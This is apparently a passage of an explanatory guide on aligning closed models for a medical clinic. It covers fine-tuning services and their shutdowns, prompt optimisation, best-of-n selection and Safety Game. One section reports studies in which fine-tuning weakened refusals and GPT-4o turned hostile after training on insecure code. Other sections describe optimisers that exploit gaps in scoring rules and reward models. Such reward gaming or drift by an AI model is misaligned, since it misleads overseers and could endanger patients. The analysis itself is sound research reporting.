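The method would not suit all of the clinic's cases. OpenAI advises using it for tasks on which independent experts agree, but physicians disagree about the urgency of some cases, so it would be harder to teach the model to state its uncertainty in those. OpenAI also warns against tasks where a lucky guess earns a high score. With four levels of urgency, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the clinic would do well to base a good share of the score on the wording of the reply. Google Cloud recommends reinforcement tuning for a broader range of tasks, including creative writing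 and matching human preferences, provided the customer has some way to judge the answers.

The grader determines what the training rewards, but the provider still chooses the algorithm. The clinic could not write its own loss function, such as one that penalises any change in how the model answers questions unrelated to medicine. Tinker does allow custom loss functions for open-weight models. The clinic also would not see the gradients, activations or weights.

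OpenAI told customers in 2024 that tuned models "remain entirely under your control". Customers do control who may use a tuned model, but they can't copy it or move it to another provider, and they can use it only while the provider keeps running it.

### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI launched its current self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023 with GPT-3.5. The company later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it. Customers could eventually tune GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, and they could apply reinforcement fine-tuning to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They could also tune two older base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI never added GPT-5 or any later model to the service.

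The closure has three steps, which OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of retirements, sets out:

- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

The clinic, as a newcomer, has therefore had no access since May. Customers who already have tuned models can use them until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI has scheduled tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, babbage-002 and davinci-002 for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The rest, which are tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, are scheduled to shut down with their base models on 14 January 2027. Anyone who starts a job on the last permitted day will be able to use the tuned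 model for at most eight days.

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy, stated on the same page, is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI gives no reason there for the shorter notice. A customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had asked in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money spent on the model would be wasted. Another user replied that six months' warning was likely. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team.

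On 4 January 2024, OpenAI shut down its original fine-tuning service, and customers lost every model they had trained there. They had about four months' notice and could train again on newer models. In October 2024, OpenAI ended new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002 but gave customers two more years to use the models they had already tuned.

This time OpenAI's suggested replacements are ordinary models that customers can't tune on its platform. For tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano it named GPT-5.4 nano, which it now plans to shut down on 1 April 2027, little more than five months after the models it was meant to replace. A customer can keep its training examples and use them to test the new model or as examples in prompts, but it loses the training itself. Customers who rely on prompts, such as Penda Health, which built its tool on GPT-4o, also have to test again when a model is shut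 down, but they can reuse their prompts.

### Microsoft's longer schedule

Microsoft hosts many of OpenAI's models and treats tuned versions more generously. Under Microsoft's schedule of June 2026, a tuned model can stay in use for a year after its base model retires:

| Tuned versions of | Shutdown at OpenAI | Shutdown at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, babbage-002, davinci-002 | 23 October 2026 | Not on the schedule |
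| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

Existing Microsoft customers can also keep training these models for at least six months after the base model retires. New customers can't, and Microsoft's schedule gave them until 14 October 2026 to start with GPT-4.1. A company that tuned GPT-4.1 at OpenAI cannot move the tuned model to Microsoft, because it never had the weights. It would have had to train again at Microsoft, with the same examples, by then.

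Microsoft's extension of support suggests that a small number of customers depend heavily on tuned models. The Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Microsoft also lets customers tune GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model that outsiders can tune. Its reinforcement fine-tuning service, introduced in late 2025, teaches the model to use a customer's software tools while it reasons. In May 2026, Microsoft moved the service from preview to what it calls gated general availability (Microsoft, 2026). Customers need approval to use it, but those approved get Microsoft's usual guarantees of service and support.

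Even with approval, the clinic would gain little by starting from GPT-5. OpenAI is retiring the model from its own API on 11 December 2026, and Microsoft plans to retire the base version in February 2027, according to its June schedule. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 does about as well on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the clinic could tune it on Tinker without approval and keep the adapter. The main reason to accept the limits of OpenAI's hosted tuning was a stronger base model, and OpenAI no longer clearly offers one.

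### Claude, Gemini and Nova

Anthropic let customers fine-tune one model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon gave the model legacy status on 10 March 2026, which barred new tuning jobs, and set its end of life for 10 September. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, wrote in May that Claude could still be tuned on Bedrock, but customers had been unable to start new jobs since March.

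No later Claude model appears to have replaced it. Microsoft's catalogue included eight Claude models in June 2026, up to Opus 4.7 and the restricted Mythos Preview. But Microsoft's list of models for supervised fine-tuning has none from Anthropic, though it has models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, NTT and Microsoft itself. A clinic that prefers Claude therefore has to use the model as Anthropic trained it.

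Google, by contrast, has added reinforcement tuning for two recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, alongside the supervised and preference tuning it offers for some Gemini models. A customer can start with supervised fine-tuning and then apply reinforcement tuning to the result, so the clinic could first teach Gemini the form of its replies with a few hundred examples and then use a grader to correct their urgency. Customers can also choose between two settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, and include images and audio in the training data. Gemini 3.5 Flash also accepts video.

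Google Cloud does not list any Pro model for reinforcement tuning. Pro is the more capable tier, so the newest method excludes Google's strongest models. The service also works only through a beta version of Google's API, and customers may hesitate to build a medical product on beta software.

Amazon lets customers fine-tune its closed Nova models, and in December 2025 it added reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite, one of the smaller ones.

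| Provider | Methods | Newest tunable model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement | GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement | GPT-5, by reinforcement | By approval, since May 2026 |
| Google | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Gemini 3.5 Flash, by reinforcement | Beta API only |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Supervised | Claude 3 Haiku | No new jobs since 10 March 2026; end of life 10 September 2026 |
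| Amazon | Supervised, reinforcement | Nova 2 Lite, by reinforcement | Open since December 2025 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is probably the clinic's best candidate in the table, because it is a recent model and the clinic could write the grader itself. The clinic would have to test whether a tuned Flash model judges patients' messages better than an untuned model from a higher tier.

### Why providers restrict tuning

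OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting has become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. As recently as 2025, an OpenAI report for businesses had made fine-tuning one of its seven lessons and compared it to having a suit tailored.

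The explanation is plausible for much of what customers did with the service. OpenAI's guide lists four main uses: classification, nuanced translation, producing output in a particular format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. A model that follows instructions better needs less training for at least the last two.

It fits other customers less well. The same guide recommends collecting a large model's best answers and training a small model on them to handle a specific task about as well for less money. A company that did this for speed or price doesn't get those benefits from a larger model and a longer prompt. The clinic needs replies that convey enough urgency, which isn't mainly a matter of format either. Good instruction-following helps only if someone finds an instruction that produces such replies, and Linzmayer and colleagues did not report that anyone had.

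Some outside observers agree with OpenAI. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky for vendors and users compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged. Sawers published these opinions on the site of Tessl, which sells tools for the second approach, and Arize also has a commercial interest in it.

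Falling demand doesn't fully explain the closure, because a service with few users is worth closing only if it costs something to run. One customer on OpenAI's forum suggested that OpenAI won't have spare GPUs until its new Stargate data centres open. Another, in a separate thread titled *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the company might want to save money. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation.

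Their guess fits how tuned models work. If each customer's model has its own full set of weights, the provider has to keep a separate copy in memory or load it when a request arrives, even if that customer sends only a few requests an hour. Adapters avoid most of this expense, but each one needs the exact base model it was trained on. OpenAI can't free the GPUs that run GPT-4.1 while it still serves even one customer's adapter for it. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that on-demand GPUs were sold out, which would have raised this cost. But it can't be prohibitive for every provider, since Google is expanding its service and Microsoft has extended its own. Google also charges more for requests to tuned Gemini models, which presumably covers some of the expense.

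Makers may also fear that competitors will copy their models. That is a good reason to keep the weights private, since a competitor with the weights would have the whole model. It is a weaker reason to end hosted tuning, because customers never receive the weights that way. A competitor that wants to train its own model on OpenAI's answers can collect them through the ordinary API.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

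Safety may also be a reason, though it is not among those Sawers quotes from OpenAI's email. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing code with undisclosed security holes, and the tuned model then gave hostile or dangerous advice in reply to some unrelated questions.

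Screening the training file can't fully prevent this, because a harmless file contains nothing to reject. The provider also has to test the tuned model, as OpenAI does with its 13 categories, and repeat the test for every job each customer runs. Customers who only write prompts share a model that the provider has already tested. Hosted tuning therefore costs the provider more to keep safe, and the cost grows with the number of customers. This cost may or may not have influenced OpenAI's decision.

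The clinic would face the same risk with any model it tuned. Training on thousands of polite, helpful replies about coughs and rashes could make the model more willing to tell a patient how many tablets make a fatal dose. OpenAI's test covers instructions for self-harm and might catch such a change before any patient used the model. If the clinic trained an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have to run that test itself.

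## Aligning a model by rewriting its prompts

Any customer of a closed model can change its prompt, even with text-only access. Most start with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer's software sends with every user's message. The clinic might write that any reply about chest pain must begin by telling the patient to go to hospital. It could do this in an afternoon without training anything, and change the wording the next day.

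Nobody can tell how well a prompt works by reading it. Sayana and colleagues cite earlier findings that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning, or reordering its examples, can change a model's results a great deal. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had software search for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would do the most damage. With a plain prompt that asked for the answer in a set format, GPT-5 Mini solved 76% of a set of competition mathematics problems. With a few remarks added about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, it solved 10%, because it ended most replies with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number. Ordinary edits rarely do this much harm, but hardly anyone would have predicted this result by reading the prompt.

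The clinic therefore has to test each version of its prompt on patients' messages whose urgency it already knows. A person might try five or ten versions, while software can try hundreds, and several research groups have automated both the writing and the testing.

### Rewriting each user's message

In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) say they work on prompts because training large models takes expensive GPUs and users cannot train models such as GPT-4 as they wish. Their method, BPO, leaves the target model unchanged and uses a small model to rewrite each user's message into one that should get a better answer.

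The training data came from public collections of prompts with better and worse answers, rated by people or by GPT-4. Filtering left about 14,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. ChatGPT was asked to compare each prompt's two answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, and then to rewrite the prompt, without losing any of its information, so that a model would be more likely to answer in the preferred way.

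Finally, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on the pairs of original and rewritten prompts. It learned to produce the rewrite from the original alone, because there are no answers to compare when it is in use. For example, it turned "Tell Me About Harry Potter" into a request for "a detailed overview of the Harry Potter franchise" that covers its origins, main characters, magical world and themes.

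The phrase "without Model Training" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the target model. Training the small model that rewrites the prompts takes 112 GB of memory by the 16-byte rule, or two H100s. If each pair has 300 tokens, the three passes that Cheng and colleagues made would take about 25 H100-minutes. That costs little, and one rewriter can serve any number of target models.

Cheng and colleagues tested BPO on four sets of 80 to 252 prompts. For each prompt, a judge model compared the target model's answers to the original and rewritten versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons BPO won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over the four sets.

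| Target model | Margin, GPT-4 as judge | Margin, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude 2 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Google's text-bison | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 17.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 18.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 13.1 | 12.8 |

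With BPO, GPT-3.5 won 54% of the comparisons, lost 32% and tied the rest, which gives the 22-point margin. GPT-4's smaller margin came mostly from one test set, where it led by 28 points, compared with 2 to 6 points on the other three.

No people judged the answers. GPT-4's judging instructions listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to reward, and BPO's rewrites often add requests for more detail. GPT-4 was also told to ignore length, but some of the margin may still reflect a preference for fuller answers, which a patient with chest pain, for example, doesn't need.

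The preference data made a large difference. When Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the prompts without showing it good and bad answers, GPT-3.5's margin was 4.6 instead of 22.0. A clinic that asks a chatbot to improve its prompt is using this weaker method.

They also compared BPO with training the target model's weights, using Vicuna because its weights are open. BPO beat PPO by 13.8 points on the smaller Vicuna and 7.9 on the larger, but they ran PPO for only one pass over the data, and a longer or better-tuned run might have done better. They conclude that BPO outperforms DPO too, but the margins were 0.2 and 0.9 points, which is a tie on test sets of this size, though still a good result for a method that leaves the weights unchanged. BPO also improved the models already trained with DPO, by 12.8 and 11.2 points, so the two methods seem to correct partly different faults.

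All of these target models are now old. The closed ones date from 2023 or earlier, and BPO helped GPT-4 less than half as much as GPT-3.5. If newer models follow instructions better, as OpenAI told developers when it closed its fine-tuning service, they may also need less help with vague requests, and BPO's margin on a 2026 model could be much smaller than these figures.

Rewriting a user's message can also change what the user asked. BPO turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about car security, which a public chatbot's owner might welcome. But when a prompt asked for five facts from an included passage about dolphins, BPO dropped the passage. Cheng and colleagues also found that BPO tends to alter long texts that users want summarised. If BPO dropped the words "since this morning" from a patient's message, the reply could be dangerously wrong. The clinic would be safer if it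 improved its own standing instructions and left patients' messages unchanged.

### Searching for one good prompt

Most automatic methods look for a single standing prompt. They propose some prompts, score each one on a set of examples, keep the best and propose variations on those. In symbols, they look for

p* = the prompt p with the highest average of score(answer to x under p)

where the average runs over the example inputs x. The search needs only the model's answers, so text-only access is enough. The customer has to supply the examples and a way to score answers, much as in reinforcement fine-tuning.

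A search can also produce a prompt that suits a few examples but gives worse results on the rest. Cheng and colleagues tested OPRO, an earlier method in which a language model proposes new prompts based on the scores of previous ones. One of the prompts it selected for summarising was "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?", which makes no sense for most texts. OPRO lowered GPT-3.5's scores in more than half of the task categories.

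GEPA, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, gets more out of each trial by using written feedback as well as scores. It divides the examples into one set for learning and another for comparing prompts. Then it repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool of candidates and runs the target model with it on a few learning examples.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or a grader's reasons, and writes a revised prompt.
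3. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same few examples and discards it if the score has not improved.
4. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the prompt on the comparison set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set. A nurse at the clinic could give feedback such as "this reply should have mentioned the hospital first". This would provide the model that revises the prompt with far more information than a score of 0.4.

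GEPA draws each prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one comparison example, favouring those that do best on many. With Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, this raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points. Always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, because the search got stuck on variations of one idea.

The resulting prompts can be long. In a system that answers questions by searching documents twice, the original prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to produce a query. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, some of it very specific. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Customers pay for the extra words with every request.

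Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trained Qwen3 8B's weights through a LoRA adapter. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs for each task, where a trial run is one scored attempt at an example.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
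| IFBench (obeying exact constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks while protecting privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks and used about a sixth as many trial runs on average. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer runs counts only those GEPA needed to reach its best prompt, which on IFBench was 678. GRPO did clearly better on AIME, where instructions may not make up for the practice at mathematics that the model needs. The comparison also favours GEPA somewhat, because GRPO had only 24,000 runs, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent reinforcement learning projects have used up to hundreds of thousands. Still, GEPA was usually the better choice for the number of runs a small organisation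 might manage. It also works on closed models, and raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2.

These scores measure task success, and only two of the tasks, IFBench and PUPA, come close to what the clinic would mean by alignment. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained less than 2 points on IFBench and 11 on PUPA. None of the tasks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, admits uncertainty or conveys enough urgency.

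The clinic could use GEPA to adjust the urgency of the model's replies if it wrote a suitable scoring rule, but the search would exploit any gap in that rule. If the rule penalised only replies with too little urgency, GEPA might well find a prompt that makes the model send every patient with a cough to the emergency department. The clinic would have to penalise excess urgency too and read the winning prompt before using it, which it could not do with an adapter.

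Newer results are more modest. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six search methods, including GEPA, on eight models solving chess puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one method, and the largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The other four, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with any method. GEPA raised six models' average scores, but never by much more than 2 points. A method that adds worked examples to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

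Chess may be an unusually hard case for prompting, since a prompt can't make a model much better at seeing several moves ahead. The clinic's problem looks easier. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, often judged urgency correctly but failed to convey it in conversation, and a better instruction might get it to do so.

The chess study cost about $800 for 141 searches and some baseline tests, or less than $6 a search, although the answers were mostly very short. The better puzzle scores did not lead to significantly better moves when three of the improved models played games from standard openings. If the clinic tunes its prompt on single messages, it should therefore also test the prompt in whole conversations.

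### Training a model to write the prompts

BPO's small model learned by imitating ChatGPT's rewrites. Reinforcement learning can instead train such a model, called a prompter, on the results of its own prompts. The prompter writes a prompt, the frozen target model answers, and a score for the answer is used to update the prompter's weights. Training doesn't require gradients from the target model, so the target can be closed.

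Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, worked out a theory of this arrangement. Their prompter turns a user's prompt x into a new prompt x′, and the frozen model's answer to x′ is y. Training looks for the prompter ρ that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ · KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀)

Here r is a reward model's score, ρ₀ is the prompter before this training, KL measures how far ρ has moved from ρ₀, and λ sets how strongly training penalises this distance. The reward model scores the answer against the original prompt x, which discourages rewrites that change the question.

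Their main theorem compares the best such prompter, ρ*, with ideal RLHF on the target model itself. It limits how much reward a user loses by training the prompter instead:

reward with RLHF − reward with the prompter ≤ r_max · D₁ + r_max · D₂ − λ · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀)

r_max is the largest possible reward. D₁ is the average distance between the RLHF-trained model's answers and the frozen model's, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). D₂ is the same distance between the frozen model's answers to the original prompts and its answers to the untrained prompter's rewrites.

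D₁ doesn't depend on the prompter, so training the prompter can't reduce that term. Intuitively, a prompter can only draw out answers that the frozen model would give to some prompt. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the real loss may be far smaller. A lower limit would show how much prompting must lose, but Trivedi and colleagues leave that to future work.

The upper limit is also likely to be loose. Two models that differ slightly at each token can differ almost completely over a reply of 500 tokens, so D₁ will often be close to 1. The first term alone then allows a loss about as large as the whole reward scale, so the clinic could not use the theorem to decide between prompting and training.

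The experiments are more informative, though small. Trivedi and colleagues trained two small prompters for frozen open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They tested them on three datasets, with GPT-4 judging responses to 100 prompts in each comparison. The model with a prompter beat the same model without one in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. It won on 46 to 67 of the 100 prompts and lost on 23 to 46. Its average reward came close to that of the same model after RLHF. They did not compare their prompters with BPO, GEPA or any other way of improving prompts.

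Sayana and colleagues at Google made that comparison in 2026. They used GRPO to train Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. For most of the reasoning tasks, the prompter also saw a selection of its earlier prompts with their scores and written criticism from another model. On the two tasks where they tested this addition, it cut training steps by about half or more but raised the final scores by less than 3 points.

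On a task about finding errors in sequences of brackets, the trained prompter raised Flash's success rate from 63% to 91%, while GEPA raised it to 79%. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the prompter raised it from 53% to 90%, and GEPA to 68%. The prompter also beat GEPA on two simulated customer-service jobs, in which the model had to use software tools and follow a company's rules. In the retail job, the prompter raised success from 74% to 91%, compared with 83% for GEPA. Following a company's rules is part of what a deployer means by alignment, but the score depended only on whether the database ended up correct, so a rude reply would not have lowered it.

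The bracket and logic tests had fewer than 50 examples each, so the advantage over GEPA is uncertain. Sayana and colleagues also kept only the best prompts from each training run and did not test whether the prompter could write good prompts for new tasks. Training a second model may not be worthwhile for a clinic with one task, since GEPA can search for a prompt through an ordinary API. An outsider would also have to train an open-weight prompter, such as a Llama or Qwen model.

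### Moving a prompt to another model

The main objection to all this work is that providers often replace their models, and a prompt tuned to correct one model's mistakes may not help a successor that makes different ones.

Some prompts tuned on one model also help others. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The bracket prompt that gained 28 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 on the larger Pro model and 5 on the smaller Flash-Lite. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the prompts the search started from.

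Prompts transferred less well in other tests. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped tuned system prompts between models and tested them on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *APO-DD* (2026) moved prompts for untangling overlapping chat conversations from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B. One version matched or beat the starting prompt on Gemma, but another that had consistently helped Qwen did worse than the starting prompt in most settings.

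Lesort and colleagues ran the broadest test, pairing tuned prompts with models they weren't tuned on. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A large gain on the old model doesn't mean the prompt will suit the new one. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. A prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, a much weaker model that can only choose from a list of moves, raised the scores of all seven others, by up to 3.1 points.

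The objection is therefore partly right. Tuned prompts often help other models, but less than they help the model they were tuned for, and in the chess study about one in three made performance worse. None of these tests moved a prompt from a model to its direct successor, the change customers most often face, and none measured safety or tone. BPO's rewriter may transfer better, since it learned from many models' answers and helped all ten targets, but Cheng and colleagues tested it only on models from the same period.

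When its model changes, the clinic should test the old prompt against a plain one and then repeat the search on the new model, which mainly requires a few thousand more requests.

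## Aligning a model by choosing or correcting its answers

A model can give a different reply each time it receives the same prompt, because the software picks each token partly at random. Even with the clinic's best prompt, some replies to a patient with chest pain will convey more urgency than others. The clinic can request several replies and send only the best one, or have a smaller model correct a reply before the patient sees it. Both approaches leave the large model unchanged, and most versions need only its text output.

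### Best-of-n

In best-of-n, the clinic's software sends the same request n times, a reward model scores each reply, and the software returns the highest-scoring reply. The reward model can be a small open-weight model on the clinic's own computer or a general model given grading instructions.

Suppose a patient writes that their chest has felt tight since this morning, and the software draws four replies:

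| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "This is often muscle strain. Rest and see how you feel tomorrow." | −1.2 |
| "You may want to see a doctor if it continues." | −0.4 |
| "Chest tightness has many causes. Book an appointment this week." | 0.3 |
| "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack." | 2.1 |

The software returns the last reply, which scored 1.8 points higher than the runner-up. By the formula that relates scores to preferences, people would prefer the last reply to the runner-up 86% of the time.

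Selection changes how often patients see each kind of reply, much as fine-tuning would. A simple bound limits the change, measured by the KL divergence between the answers best-of-n returns and the model's ordinary answers:

KL(best-of-n ‖ model) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u for the best draw is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if no two answers have the same score, and an upper limit if some do.

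For n = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The density never exceeds n, so best-of-16 can make any answer at most 16 times as likely as before. RLHF has no such limit, only a penalty that discourages drift from the original model.

Each further sample helps less. The last column of this table assumes that scores follow a bell curve:

| n | Limit on KL (nats) | Average percentile of the chosen answer | Average gain in score (standard deviations) |
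|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98 | 2.34 |

Going from one sample to four adds about one standard deviation, while going from 16 to 64 adds less than 0.6. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* that gains fell off sharply beyond 16 samples on their benchmarks.

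More samples can also do harm, because the reward model only estimates what people want and may give its highest score to a bad reply. Suppose one reply in 100 contains a confident, reassuring paragraph that the reward model wrongly rates above everything else. With one sample, 1% of patients get such a reply. With 16 samples, 15% do, and with 100 samples, 63% do, even though the average score keeps rising.

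Small errors spread evenly over all replies do less damage. If the errors vary as much as the replies' real quality, and both follow bell curves, half of the gain in score reflects better replies, and extra samples still help. The clinic can't tell from the scores which kind of error its reward model makes. To find out, nurses would have to read a sample of the winning replies at the value of n the clinic plans to use. *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) names imperfect reward functions as a common weakness of methods that steer a model while it answers.

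Best-of-n also can't return a reply that the model never writes. If each reply is good with probability p, the chance of at least one good reply among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 samples, the chance of getting at least one good reply is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and zero when p is zero. The clinic can't work out p for a particular message from an error rate measured over many patients. If a model conveys too little urgency in 26% of cases, it might give a poor reply to any message about a quarter of the time, and best-of-n with a good reward model would nearly eliminate the problem. But best-of-n would change nothing if the model instead gives poor replies every time to a quarter of the messages. The clinic can check which is happening by drawing 20 replies to each of its test messages.

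### Choosing the prompt and the number of samples together

Prompt searches such as GEPA normally score a prompt on one answer per example, which can pick the wrong prompt if the clinic then uses best-of-n. Suppose prompt A's replies always score 6, while prompt B's score 9 in 30% of attempts and 4 in the rest. With one sample, A is better because B averages 5.5. With eight samples, B produces at least one 9 in 94% of cases and its best reply averages 8.7, while A's best is still 6.

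Mahmud and colleagues give a similar example for majority voting, in which the software draws several answers and returns the most common one. One prompt gets the right answer to a hard question 40% of the time and to an easy question 90% of the time. A second prompt gets each question right 62% of the time. With a single answer, the first prompt averages 65% and the second 62%. With ten votes, the first falls to about 63%, because the most common answer to the hard question is usually wrong, while the second rises to about 77%. The clinic could use majority voting to pick one of four levels of urgency, but not to pick a reply, since two replies would rarely match.

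Their method, IAPO, therefore treats each combination of a prompt and a sample count as one option. For best-of-n, the value of an option is

(weighted score of the best answer) − (cost weight × total cost of all n answers)

The customer sets the weights, for example 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, along with a weight for cost. Each option pairs one of 20 prompts with a number of samples from 1 to 32, which makes 640 options. In each of ten rounds, the search tests the remaining options on example requests and drops the worse half. It saves requests by reusing answers. A batch of 32 answers can also serve as four separate groups of eight, and the software can rescore the same answers under different weights.

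Mahmud and colleagues tested IAPO, which chooses the prompt and the sample count together, on four real tasks and two simulated ones, using Llama 3.3 70B as a stand-in for a closed model. IAPO improved the cost-adjusted score by up to 50% over choosing only a prompt and drawing one answer, but much of that gain comes from drawing more answers. A fairer comparison is with choosing the prompt first and the sample count afterwards. IAPO beat that method by up to 25%, though the two did about equally well on a set of common-sense questions. IAPO found good combinations with as few as 5,000 model calls.

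One weakness of the best-of-n tests is that the same reward models picked the answers and measured the improvement. If selection had exploited the reward models' mistakes, the result would still have looked like a gain. IAPO also doesn't write prompts. ChatGPT wrote the candidates for these experiments, but the clinic could instead use the final pool of prompts from a GEPA search.

### Safety Game

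When a single score combines helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer can be chosen despite a serious risk. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) scores them separately. For each request, the software starts with several candidate answers and adds a safe fallback, such as "I cannot provide a response to that request." It then asks the model two yes-or-no questions about each candidate, whether it answers the request well and whether it is potentially harmful. Each score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes", counting only "yes" and "no" as possible replies.

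Subtracting the fallback's scores gives each answer i a gain in helpfulness, Mᵢ, and an extra risk, Δᵢ. The software then chooses the probability πᵢ of returning each answer by solving a linear programme:

maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ

subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T, with every πᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ πᵢ = 1

The customer sets the risk budget, T. If the solver finds no solution, the software returns the fallback. The name comes from the derivation, which treats the model as a player in a game against a user. The model has to set its probabilities without information about whether the user's intentions are good or bad.

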